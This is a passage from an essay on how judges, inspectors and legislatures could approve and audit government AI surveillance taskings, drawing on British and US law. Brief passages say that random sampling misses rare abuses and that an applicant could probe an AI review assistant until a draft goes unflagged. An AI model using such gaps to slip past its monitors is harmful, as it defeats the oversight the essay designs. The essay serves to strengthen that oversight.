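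An audit also needs records and an agency that acts on the findings. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their memory sticks, laptops and other portable devices, and both were unable to find a considerable number of them. Three years later, according to Martin, GCHQ still put its losses "in the thousands", and IPCO was disappointed by how long the investigation had taken. GCHQ says the problem was its record-keeping and that it has now fixed it.

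Sometimes there may be no record to audit. A new British regime covers intelligence services' access to datasets that other organizations hold. IPCO warns that auditing this access may often be technically impossible, or that the services may not want to leave a trail showing whom they looked up.

### Safeguards from start to finish

The European Court of Human Rights requires both prior approval and later audit for bulk interception. In its 2021 *Big Brother Watch* judgment, it divided the process into four stages: collecting the communications, applying search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. The intrusion grows at each stage, since most of the collected messages never reach an analyst.

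The court therefore demanded "end-to-end safeguards". Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. An independent body must authorize the operation at the start, when the agency defines the operation's purpose and scope. Independent supervision must continue while the operation runs, and people must have access to an independent review afterwards. The court called approval by a judge an important safeguard but would accept another approver that is independent of the executive.

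Britain's older interception regime failed this test for three reasons. A minister alone approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without first getting approval inside the agency. But the court accepted that a warrant could not list every search term, because there were too many and analysts needed to change them.

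The judgment is about intercepted messages rather than merged tax and travel records, but its approach suits an AI system that works through millions of files. For the example request, inspectors would review the whole operation afterwards, in addition to the approvals described earlier.

British practice shows how much work such inspections involve. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 across the roughly 600 public bodies it oversees. Police and other law enforcement agencies received 157, local authorities 84, prisons 53, and the intelligence agencies and Ministry of Defence 36. The rest went to other public bodies and to the departments that issue warrants. IPCO may inspect a body with many powers several times a year. Local authorities, which use few powers, first send a written account of their compliance, and IPCO then decides whether to inspect remotely or in person.

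Inspections can catch poor practice that has become routine. In 11 Scottish prisons, inspectors found that staff often monitored prisoners' communications without clear guidance. As a result, the prison service could not show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate.

For undercover police officers, Britain combines an audit with an approval. An authorization needs a Judicial Commissioner's consent to continue beyond 12 months. At about nine months, inspectors examine the operation and write a report, so the Commissioner can see what the officer has done. There were 102 such renewals in 2024.

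Renewals of AI taskings should work the same way. If the ministry wanted to keep searching for organizers after three months, inspectors would first report how many people the system had flagged, how many of them were innocent and what officials had done with the names. IPCO is also building a feature that lets judges mark a warrant for later inspection. A judge who doubted the ministry's stated error rate could approve a short trial and have inspectors check the actual rate.

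### How Britain rations its judges

British public bodies made 363,656 authorizations in 2024, about a third more than in 2020. Judges could not have considered them all, and the law does not require them to. The most intrusive requests must go to judges, and other people decide the rest, as IPCO's figures show.

| Power | Authorizations in 2024 | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communications data | 345,567 | Mostly IPCO staff. Police approve their most urgent requests themselves, and some national security requests bypass IPCO |
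| Directed surveillance, such as secretly following someone in the street | 7,157 | Usually a senior official in the same body |
| Interception and hacking of particular targets | 6,086 | A minister or police chief, then a judge |

The number of communications data authorizations barely changed in 2025, at 346,998, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Applications to IPCO rose by 6%. Judicial Commissioners considered 6,543 warrants, including those for bulk powers and datasets, which is fewer than one for every 50 communications data authorizations.

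Rationing judges' time is sensible, since a request to identify the owner of a phone number is usually less intrusive than reading that person's messages. But small requests add up, and in 2024 agencies outside the intelligence services obtained around 1.4 million items of communications data. The boundaries between categories can also be unclear. IPCO says some electronic payments appear to generate communications data, which affects how the police may obtain financial records. An AI system that draws on many types of record would raise this problem constantly.

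Agencies may also choose whichever category suits them. Police can mark a communications data request "Priority 2", which asks IPCO staff to handle it within six working hours. The share of requests with this label more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%. Inspectors found that some bodies were misusing the label, and the extra load was delaying routine requests. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18% by November. For AI taskings, the approver should therefore define the categories and check how officials apply them.

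### When there is no time to ask

In an emergency, both countries let the government act before a judge approves. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant but must tell a Judicial Commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to decide whether to approve it. If the judge refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The judge can also order it to destroy what it collected. Even with the judge's approval, an urgent warrant lasts only until the fifth working day unless the minister renews it.

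About 9% of targeted interception warrants in 2024 were urgent (264 of 3,058), as were about 19% of hacking warrants (565 of 3,028). The urgent exception is therefore used regularly, though most warrants still take effect only after a judge approves them.

In 2015 the Independent Surveillance Review, a panel convened by the Royal United Services Institute, proposed giving the judge 14 days to review an urgent national security warrant, much longer than the deadline Britain adopted. The panel also wanted enough qualified judges to be available throughout the year.

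Under FISA, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance if the facts would justify a court order but there is no time to get one. They must have someone tell a FISC judge at the time and must apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use or disclose what it learned about Americans, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. Congress set the deadline for applying at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

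These deadlines suit a wiretap better than an AI system. A wiretap collects calls as people make them, so a refusal on the third day still protects later conversations. But the ministry's AI system could search every record and send its list to the police within an hour. Because the British deadline counts only working days, a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week before the judge had to rule.

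A judge should be on call at all hours to rule on urgent AI taskings within 12 hours. Until the judge rules, the ministry should see only the results it needs for the emergency. Suppose the police learn on Friday night that someone plans to set fire to an occupied hostel. They could search at once for the suspect's phone, but the system would keep the names of everyone else near the hostel sealed. If the judge refused, the ministry would have to delete the results and list everyone who had seen them.

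Officials should have to show that the threat is urgent, not just that the software is fast. The search for protest organizers might take four minutes, but it concerns cars that burned last week, so the search would still be useful if a judge took two days to review it.

### How many taskings can judges read?

If the nine judges proposed earlier for an AI approval body each spend six hours a day reading requests, at 30 minutes per request, each judge can read 12 a day. All nine together can read 108 a day, or about 23,800 a year if each works 220 days.

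British judges could now spend about thirty minutes on each case. In October 2024 IPCO moved from 15 Commissioners working 90 days a year to 13 working 80, cutting the total from 1,350 judge-days to 1,040. At six hours a day, they could spend 57 minutes on each of the 6,543 warrants from 2024. That year the judges also considered 515 requests for intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home, and carried out 3,265 reviews under the American data agreement. Including those leaves about 36 minutes per case, before subtracting any time spent helping with inspections.

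The ministry's first request would take much longer, because the judge would need to understand the error rates, hear the advocate and perhaps order a trial. If the panel received 200 such taskings a year and each took two judge-days, they would use 400 of its 1,980 days. In the remaining time, the judges could read about 19,000 shorter requests, or 86 per working day. That would be enough for a second lock on major taskings and the more sensitive searches within them.

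A judge could not come close to approving each step that AI agents take. If the government ran 1,000 agents and each opened ten people's files an hour, day and night, they would open 240,000 files a day.

| Requests a day | Judges needed at 30 minutes each | Time per request with nine judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 108 | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 84 | about 3 minutes |
| 5,000 | 417 | 39 seconds |
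| 240,000 | 20,000 | less than a second |

No country would appoint 20,000 judges for this. More likely, nine judges would keep approving requests without reading them. Even a small overload would put pressure on them. If the panel received 120 requests a day and could read 108, it would have a backlog of 1,200 after 100 working days, and a new request would wait more than two weeks. Ministers would complain, and the judges could clear the queue by spending a little less time on each file.

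Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, called the growing volume of applications and his limited resources "a persistent concern" in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025). He added that AI was making the work more technical. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* that British intelligence agencies probably already use AI to summarize documents, pick out key facts and profile people. It argues that the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* leaves serious gaps in controlling these uses.

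### Ways to stretch the judges' time

Judges can handle more activity by approving taskings instead of single actions, but someone still has to check what the AI agents do under each approval. Inspectors could examine a random sample of the agents' actions. If 1% of the actions break the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Reviewing that sample is feasible, since at 30 minutes per action it would take one inspector 25 days.

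Random sampling is bad at catching rare abuses. If one action in 10,000 breaks the rules, the agents commit 24 violations a day, yet a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. An official who looks up a single political rival would almost certainly escape detection. Inspectors should therefore examine every search that involves a politician, journalist or protest group, and use random samples to test whether the system is labelling those searches correctly. The agency must not know in advance which actions the inspectors will sample.

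Under a system of risk tiers, a judge would approve the most dangerous actions, trained staff would approve others, and the rest would be audited later, much as in Britain now. But low-risk steps can add up. Looking up one phone's location every evening for a year can reveal where the owner worships and whom they sleep with. The tier should therefore depend on how much the system has collected about a person in total, so that the hundredth lookup might need a judge's approval even if the first did not.

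A judge can also set limits within which the system may act without further approval. For the narrower protest search, the judge could limit the system to phones that were within 100 metres of two burning cars, at most 5,000 owners, and two weeks of travel records. The system could run thousands of steps within those limits, but the ministry would have to ask the judge again for a third week of records.

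An envelope protects people only if it rules out something officials might want to do. In British bulk warrants, intelligence services list the operational purposes for which staff may examine the data. IPCO reports that the services rely on the full list in the vast majority of these warrants and have never applied to change a purpose. It thinks some descriptions may be too general, although the services may also need broad ones to respond to a crisis. If the ministry's AI system never reached the limits of its envelope, inspectors should ask whether the judge had made them too broad.

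A judge can enforce the forecast in an application by requiring the system to stop automatically if it exceeds a set limit. The ministry predicted that its narrower search would flag about 190 people. The judge could require the system to pause before attaching any names if it flagged more than 250. Applications should also explain what happens if the system malfunctions. In 2024 IPCO criticized the prison service for a surveillance application that made no provision for equipment malfunctioning or switching on by accident.

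Stopping a system can also cause harm. Pausing one that is tracking a kidnapper's car could lead to the victim's death, so it should alert a person and continue for a short time. A numerical limit might not have caught GCHQ's faulty method, since it affected only a few people. A rule that suspended the method after one confirmed misidentification might have spared some of the others, if GCHQ had learned of the first mistake in time.

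### Should AI help the approver?

If AI systems produce the requests, other AI systems could help judges read them. They could compare an application with the ministry's earlier ones, find figures that do not match and pick out unusual searches from millions of log entries. They could check all 240,000 daily file openings, while human inspectors would look at a few hundred.

IPCO began exploring AI tools in late 2024. It says it will keep "a human in the loop" and will not hand its decisions to AI. This is a sound rule for assigning responsibility, but it does not guarantee that the human exercises judgment, because a judge who approved an AI system's recommendation every second would still be in the loop.

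People often trust machine advice too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

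In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A judge with an AI assistant could fail in the same ways, by overlooking an omission that the assistant did not flag or by accepting a bad recommendation.

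Organizations may not notice when this happens. In March 2026 Britain's data protection regulator reported on AI hiring tools, using evidence from more than 30 employers. Many of these employers thought the tools only supported human decisions when in practice nobody was meaningfully involved, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Cyber Security*.

Judges, unlike hiring managers, radiologists and volunteers in a simulator, have to give reasons for their decisions, and they may be more sceptical. An assistant that often finds missing facts could also improve decisions overall, even if judges sometimes trust it too much. The approval body could test this by taking 100 old applications, removing an important fact from 20 of them, and comparing how many omissions its own judges spot with and without the assistant.

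The assistant should list questions and point to the relevant pages, without recommending approval or refusal. The judge should write down a provisional view before reading the list. Staff could also test whether judges are still reading carefully by adding a few deliberately flawed applications to their normal caseload, as airport security managers test screeners with fake weapons.

An assistant could safely be allowed to pause an action or send it to a judge, since a mistaken pause usually causes only delay. It should not be able to approve a tasking that needs a second lock, because a mistake there could expose innocent people to arrest. If the ministry could test drafts against the assistant, it could try thousands of wordings until one was not flagged. The judges should therefore deny applicants access to the assistant and have staff read a random selection of the requests it did not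 flag.

### Actions too fast for any approval

A few AI actions have to happen within seconds. A defensive system may need to disconnect an infected computer from a hospital network before the malware spreads, jam a drone flying at a crowd, or fire at an incoming missile. Nobody can read an application for approval in that time, and a human supervisor may not be able to intervene either.

An approver can still decide beforehand what the system may do. For the hospital network, the approval could allow the system to isolate the health service's own computers but forbid it to break into the machines the attacker is using. Those machines may be hijacked computers at another hospital, and a counterattack could shut that hospital down. Fast systems should also use reversible actions when they can. For example, the system could isolate a computer for 15 minutes, after which a person would have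 to decide whether to extend the isolation.

Audit has to do more of the work in these cases, so the conditions for it should be in place before anyone switches the system on:

- The system records what it detected, what it did, which version of the model was running and what instructions it had. The agency cannot edit this record.
- The agency keeps the old version of the model and the data it received, so that inspectors can run the event again. Models can give different answers to the same input, so they may need to run it many times.
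- The agency reports any action that harmed someone within 24 hours, and inspectors examine every one. They also sample the rest, including cases where the system could have acted but did not.
- Inspectors can suspend the system while they investigate. If the action was unlawful, a judge can order the agency to delete data or compensate people.

An agency that cannot meet these conditions should not let the system act alone. The records will contain private information about innocent people, so keeping them conflicts with the rule that agencies should delete such information quickly. The inspectors could hold a sealed copy for a fixed period after the agency deletes its own.

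Inspectors also need to know what happened to the people affected. GCHQ's logs could have shown its faulty method working as designed. To find the error, someone had to learn that the people stopped at the airport were innocent and connect those stops to the method that had picked them out.

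## Constitutional objections to judges approving executive action

A country's constitution might not let judges approve important AI taskings, even if they had time to read them all. The US Constitution gives executive power to the president and lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies". Critics have cited both rules against FISA and later proposals to copy it. In Britain, Parliament can give judges almost any job, so the argument there is mostly about who should answer to the public for the decision.

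### Can there be a case with only one side?

In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Supreme Court said that federal courts may hear only disputes presented "in an adversary context", which ordinarily means between two opposing parties. A FISA application has only one party. Laurence Silberman, a former deputy attorney general, told Congress in 1978 that the proposed FISA court's secret, one-sided process was inconsistent with Article III of the Constitution.

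Silberman later became a judge and sat on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review when it heard its first appeal, *In re Sealed Case* (2002). The court dismissed his earlier argument in a footnote because it thought two Supreme Court decisions, *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) and *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), had undermined most of it.

The main reply is that judges have always issued search warrants after hearing only the police. In *Morrison*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed search warrants and wiretap orders among the one-sided tasks that federal judges have long performed. The Fourth Amendment itself provides for warrants. The law professor Steve Vladeck explains in *Why a "Drone Court" Won't Work* (2013) that courts treat the person searched as an absent opponent, who can usually object later by asking a trial judge to exclude the evidence or by suing for damages.

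Vladeck thinks this reasoning is already strained for FISA, since agencies rarely seek those orders with a trial in mind. It is more strained for Section 702, where the judge never considers an individual target. The ministry's search for protest organizers would have the same weakness. People the police arrested could challenge the search in court, but millions of others would never know that the system had read their records. A legislature could bring the procedure closer to an ordinary warrant by requiring prosecutors to tell defendants that an AI search led to them, and by letting people sue if officials broke the judge's conditions.

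A permanent advocate for the people searched would let the judge hear both sides, but might not be able to appeal in the United States. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court*, an essay published by the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, explains that only a party can appeal and that the FISC's outside advisers are not parties. Congress removed a power to appeal from an early draft of the 2015 law for this reason. The essay suggests letting the advisers flag doubtful approvals and letting the review court choose which to hear. An advocate in AI cases could flag approvals in the same way.

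### Can Congress give judges executive work?

In 1792 Congress told federal courts to decide how much to pay disabled veterans of the Revolutionary War, and let the Secretary of War revise the results. Judges in three circuits concluded that courts could not do this work. Their opinions, reported with *Hayburn's Case*, are still the starting point for the objection that judges may not do executive work. If they did, they could take over decisions that belong to elected officials, or lose their independence if a minister could overrule them.

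*Morrison* shows how much Congress can ask of judges. A 1978 law had a panel of three judges appoint an independent prosecutor to investigate senior officials, and define what the prosecutor could investigate. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because the panel had no power to supervise the investigation. It warned the panel not to exceed its powers, noting that the judges had reportedly told one prosecutor to postpone an inquiry. (The Court's separate ruling on firing the prosecutor relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which it has since overruled.)

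*Mistretta v. United States* concerned a commission, partly made up of judges, that wrote guidelines for criminal sentences. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress may give the judicial branch work other than deciding cases if the work suits the judiciary's central mission and does not intrude on another branch's powers. Writing the guidelines passed this test because judges had always chosen sentences.

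The Court also held that judges could serve on the commission as individuals. It said they may "wear two hats", but not both at the same time. It found the requirement to include judges "somewhat troublesome", but was reassured that no judge had to serve. An assignment that damaged the judiciary's integrity could still be unconstitutional.

An American approver for AI taskings could therefore be a court or a commission that includes judges. A commission could make broader policy choices, but its members would be easier to fire. A court's work would have to resemble judging, so it could approve a search under a legal test but not manage the ministry's AI programme.

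The appeal in *In re Sealed Case* arose because the FISC had overstepped in a similar way, ordering the Justice Department to invite its intelligence lawyers to every meeting at which FBI agents and prosecutors coordinated certain national security investigations. The department complained that the court was micromanaging the executive branch. The review court removed this "chaperone requirement", mainly because FISA did not require it, and added that judges should not impose such rules on how a department organizes its staff. A judge reviewing an AI tasking could bar the ministry from using tax records or limit how many phones it searches, but should avoid choosing which officials work on the project.

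### Can a judge's refusal bind the president?

The strongest precedent for requiring a judge's approval in domestic cases is the *Keith* case of 1972. Prosecutors had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with bombing a CIA office in Michigan. Without asking a judge, the Attorney General had approved wiretaps that picked up the alleged bomber's conversations. The government argued that a warrant requirement would obstruct the president's duty to protect the country, that judges could not understand the "complex and subtle factors" involved, and that secrets would leak.

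The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government without a dissent. It replied that if a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a court, they might not have probable cause. It also noted that judges had handled secrets in espionage cases before. The Court stressed the temptation to use security surveillance "to oversee political dissent", which is the main danger in the ministry's search. But it expressed no opinion about surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

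*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) provides the usual framework for the cases *Keith* left open. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. In a separate opinion that later courts adopted, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president defies Congress. In the last situation, the president can win only by showing that the Constitution gives him a power Congress cannot limit.

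*In re Sealed Case* contains the best-known support for the view that the president may order foreign intelligence searches without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review took this "for granted" and added that, if the president has that power, "FISA could not encroach on the President's constitutional power." The Bush administration later cited the decision to defend a secret programme that intercepted some international communications without FISA orders.

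The remark is weaker than it looks. The government was not asking to ignore FISA in that case, and the judges said they faced "the reverse" question of whether FISA's procedures helped to make searches reasonable. They relied on an earlier decision about surveillance conducted before FISA existed. A president's power to act when Congress has said nothing does not show that he can act after Congress has required a judge's approval. But the Supreme Court has not settled the point, so a statute on AI taskings should say explicitly that the president may not bypass the approver. Otherwise government lawyers could treat any gap in the statute as if Congress had said nothing.

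### The proposed court for targeted killings

The closest earlier proposal was to have judges approve killings. After the September 11 attacks, the United States used armed drones to kill thousands of people far from conventional battlefields. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen whom officials linked to al-Qaeda, asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, calling courts "institutionally ill-equipped" to assess battlefield decisions. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in 2011.

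The idea of a special court became mainstream in February 2013, after someone leaked a Justice Department paper defending strikes on American citizens. The paper argued that "no appropriate judicial forum" existed to review them. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, was open to such a court, and former Defense Secretary Robert Gates appeared to favour it.

Supporters disagreed about how much the court should do. *Bouncing the Executive's Blank Check* (2013) cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, a 2004 case about an American held as an enemy fighter, to argue that citizens are entitled to some involvement by a second branch even in wartime. According to Vladeck (2014), former attorney general Alberto Gonzales proposed limited review by a judge before strikes on citizens. A group of academics writing in Just Security wanted specially trained federal judges to decide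 whether there was cause for a strike, though not always in advance. The blog emptywheel described a plan that rejected the FISC as a model and would have let lawyers with security clearances argue for the targets.

In *A "Drone Court"* (2013), Jeh Johnson, who had been the Pentagon's top lawyer until a few months earlier, accepted that judges would bring independence and credibility. He expected less than one request a year if the court considered only strikes on citizens. But the government's rules for killing a citizen required answers to several questions, and he thought a judge could plausibly answer only one of them: whether the target was really a senior al-Qaeda leader plotting to kill Americans. Another was whether soldiers could capture the person instead. Johnson had seen that answer change several times in one night, and he feared that officers would recheck it less often if they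 had to return to a judge each time.

He also worried that special rules for citizens would discourage officers from finding out who was at a training camp before bombing it. AI taskings could create the same incentive if the second lock applied only once officials knew whom a search concerned, because they could leave the names out until the system had finished.

Vladeck's deepest legal objection to a drone court was that approving a strike is not comparable to issuing a warrant. A person can challenge a search after it happens, but the purpose of a drone court was to make any later case unnecessary. He also expected judges to approve strikes they doubted, because a wrong refusal could lead to many deaths. Their approval would make unlawful strikes look legitimate.

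Many judges did not want the job either. Johnson cited two former federal judges, Michael Mukasey and James Robertson, who publicly opposed it, and he imagined others refusing to provide "top cover" for the executive's hard decisions. Neal Katyal, a law professor and former acting solicitor general, argued that generalist judges lacked expertise and were unused to "lightning-fast timetables", as quoted in Reason's *To Check the President's Power of Life and Death*. He preferred a panel inside the executive branch.

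Some critics of the drone strikes also opposed a drone court. The human rights lawyer Gabor Rona, in *The pro-rule of law argument against a 'drone court'*, pointed out that killing in war generally involves no judge and is legal if it follows the laws of war. The New Republic's *Drone Courts* questioned whether judges and Congress should endorse a secret programme at all, and preferred congressional oversight.

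Congress never created the drone court. Its supporters had not agreed on which strikes it should cover, and some defenders and some critics of the strikes opposed it. President Obama said in May 2013 that a special court would raise serious constitutional issues, and his administration adopted internal rules instead. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the law professor Amos Guiora was still promoting a drone court at the end of 2014.

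Vladeck wanted Congress to let victims of a strike, or their families, sue for one dollar in damages. A court would still rule on whether the strike was legal, and lawyers with security clearances could test the secret evidence. This would work less well for AI searches, because few of the people affected would know to sue. Similarly, the Supreme Court noted in *Keith* that after-the-fact review would never reach surveillance that did not lead to a prosecution.

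### Who answers to Parliament?

British critics of judicial approval argue that ministers, unlike judges, answer to Parliament and can lose their jobs over a bad decision. When the government published its draft of the 2016 Act, Lord Hutton objected that judges, rather than ministers, would really decide whether a national security warrant took effect. Lord Bates replied for the government that a judge's involvement would increase public confidence, according to Hansard's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*.

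Anderson's *A Question of Trust* (2015) answers the accountability objection by finding that Parliament rarely if ever held ministers to account for warrants. This was partly because the law restricted what anyone could reveal about a warrant, the government neither confirmed nor denied surveillance, and prosecutors could not use intercepted messages in court. The Foreign Office had warned that judges might refuse requests that a minister would sign. Anderson replied that if ministers were tempted to sign illegal warrants, that was a strong reason to involve judges.

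Anderson thought the public could not be expected to trust ministers to be honest without a check, and a very senior police officer had told him the same. American companies were also more likely to obey a judge's warrant than a minister's because they were used to orders from judges. But he recorded a general view that requiring magistrates to approve local councils' requests had not made scrutiny more robust, so a judge's approval does not by itself ensure robust scrutiny.

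The Independent Surveillance Review, the panel at the Royal United Services Institute, proposed a larger role for ministers. It thought judges were best at applying legal tests, but ministers knew more about threats and were better placed to make political judgments about intelligence operations. The table shows who would have authorized an interception warrant under each proposal.

| Purpose | Intelligence and Security Committee | Anderson | Royal United Services Institute panel | 2016 Act |
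| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious crime | Minister | Judge | Judge | Minister, then judge |
| Terrorism at home | Minister | Judge | Minister, then judge | Minister, then judge |
| Defence and foreign policy | Minister | Judge, who would normally accept the minister's view of the country's interests | Minister, then judge | Minister, then judge |

The panel's split would be hard to apply to the search for protest organizers. A judge alone would decide if the ministry called the car burnings a serious crime, but if it called them a threat to national security, the minister would decide first and the judge would only review the decision. The 2016 Act applies one rule to both, which gives officials less reason to choose a convenient label.

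Judicial approval could also let ministers avoid blame. Lord Carlile, another former reviewer of terrorism legislation, warned in evidence published by Policy Exchange that passing responsibility to judges was "all too easy a refuge for Ministers". A minister who authorized a scandalous AI search could tell Parliament that an independent judge had found it lawful, and secrecy would prevent the judge from replying.

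The MI5 data case suggests that the double lock does not protect ministers in court. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully, even though Judicial Commissioners had approved some of the unlawful warrants. It is harder to tell whether the double lock protects ministers in Parliament. For AI taskings, the minister should have to sign first and give written reasons, so that the judge's approval cannot replace the minister's explanation.

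Britain may soon have a chance to write such a rule into law. Anderson's *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) says that changes in threats and technology, including AI, will probably require an entirely new Act for the 2030s.

### AI taskings from easiest to hardest

In the United States, requiring a judge's approval raises the fewest constitutional problems for domestic searches. *Keith* covers wiretaps in domestic security cases, and the Court left Congress room to set different standards for them than for ordinary crime. It is less clear that examining records the government already holds is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, but Congress could still require a judge's approval by statute, and the judge's work would resemble reviewing a wiretap application. Foreign intelligence searches are somewhat harder because of the unresolved claim about presidential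 power, though the FISC has approved them for decades.

Judicial approval is harder to justify for prosecutions than for searches. Suppose an AI system recommends charging 40 of the people it found. A judge can approve the search that produced the evidence, but approving the choice of defendants would come close to the supervisory power that the panel in *Morrison* lacked. Defendants can instead challenge the charges at trial, with lawyers on both sides. The judge who approved the search should not hear that trial. The Court in *Morrison* was reassured by a rule that barred the panel's judges from later cases involving the prosecutor they had appointed.

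If a welfare department wanted an AI system to stop payments to 50,000 people it suspected of fraud, a court that approved the list in advance would be doing something close to what the judges refused to do in 1792. The problem would be worse if the department could overrule the court. Congress could avoid the problem by letting each person contest the decision before a judge while the payments continue. Each challenge would be an ordinary case with two sides, but 50,000 hearings would need far more judges than one review of the list.

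Battlefield action is the hardest case for judicial approval. The president commands the armed forces, the facts change quickly, and there is no tradition of asking judges for permission to attack. A judge might be able to check how an AI system identifies members of an enemy group over several weeks, which resembles the one question Johnson thought a court could answer. But a judge could not sensibly approve each strike, and a law requiring it would probably fail in court.

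A president who used the same military AI system against protesters at home would have a much weaker claim. Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court still rejected the argument that his command of the armed forces let him take over private property at home.

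## Notifying or asking the legislature

The legislature could be the second branch where judges are a poor fit, as with military operations. Under a notification rule, officials must tell legislators about an action but can go ahead even if the legislators object. Under a consent rule, the action is illegal until the legislature agrees, so only this rule works as a second lock.

The United States has required the executive branch to notify Congress of covert action since 1974. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, would extend that model to AI, while O'Keefe would require the legislature's consent.

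### How a president approves a covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role, for example by secretly arming a rebel group. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must:

1. Decide that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security, and record this in a written finding. If there is no time, staff can note the decision when the president makes it and write the finding within 48 hours.
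2. Name in the finding every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether any outsider, such as a foreign government, will do so.
3. Report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts.
4. Tell the committees about any significant change, such as a new risk to life.

A finding cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute and, apart from the 48-hour emergency rule, it cannot authorize something that has already happened. No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. The law also bans covert actions intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

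In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can report a finding to only the Gang of Eight, made up of each party's leader in each house and its senior member on each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction, and the other committee members get only a general description. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to every committee member or give the eight fresh reasons for continuing the restriction.

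A president who gives Congress no advance notice of a covert action must fully inform both intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The law does not define "timely".

### What legislators can do with the information

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015) does not require an agency to get the committees' approval before starting a covert action. Senator Howard Baker pushed for a provision making this clear in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

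Members of Congress do have some leverage. They can object privately, and a president would have to think carefully before ignoring the leaders of both parties. The committees can hold closed hearings and demand documents, including the legal basis for the action. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, and the committees can refuse to refill it.

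The CIA can spend money already in the fund without asking Congress, so Congress may not have a chance to refuse until after the most harmful part of an operation. If the president vetoes a bill cutting off the money, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

Restricted notice weakens this leverage further. Critics complain that the eight leaders cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with other committee members. Defenders reply that the leaders can raise concerns directly with the president, and that fewer people can leak the secret.

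Officials have also disagreed about when restricted notice applies. According to Secrecy News, Dennis Blair, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told senators in 2009 that the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme and the CIA's interrogation programme were not covert actions, and that restricted notice should not have applied to either.

### From Hughes-Ryan to Iran-Contra

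For decades most legislators preferred not to know about intelligence activities. *Intelligence Oversight* (Conner 1993) recounts that Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired a subcommittee that funded intelligence, reportedly avoided the details of the CIA's budget in case he talked in his sleep.

In 1974, after revelations about secret operations in Southeast Asia and Chile, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action until the president found the action important to national security. The president also had to report the action to the appropriate committees, which eventually numbered eight.

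In 1980 Congress cut the number of committees to be notified to two, required notice beforehand in most cases and allowed restricted notice to eight leaders. Earlier that year President Carter had told no committee in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, suggested that future presidents could tell fewer people instead of nobody.

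Congress then tried to use its power over spending to limit the CIA's actions in Nicaragua, where President Reagan supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government. In 1982 Congress banned the CIA from spending money to overthrow that government, and in 1983 it capped funding for the Contras at $24 million. Early in 1984 the CIA mined three Nicaraguan harbours. Ten commercial ships hit mines, and two people died. The CIA's director admitted that he had not told Congress enough. In October 1984 Congress cut off military aid to the Contras.

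The Iran-Contra affair followed. Reagan's national security adviser testified that in July 1985 the president had orally approved arms shipments to Iran through Israel, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. In November the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, learned that his agency had helped with a shipment without a finding, and demanded one. On 5 December Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the shipments and told the CIA not to inform Congress. White House staff later used money from the arms sales to support the Contras. Congress found out only after the sales became public in November 1986, about 15 months after the first shipment.

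A senior official objected because of the finding requirement. But the president could satisfy him by signing a document after the fact, and the same document kept the sales secret from Congress.

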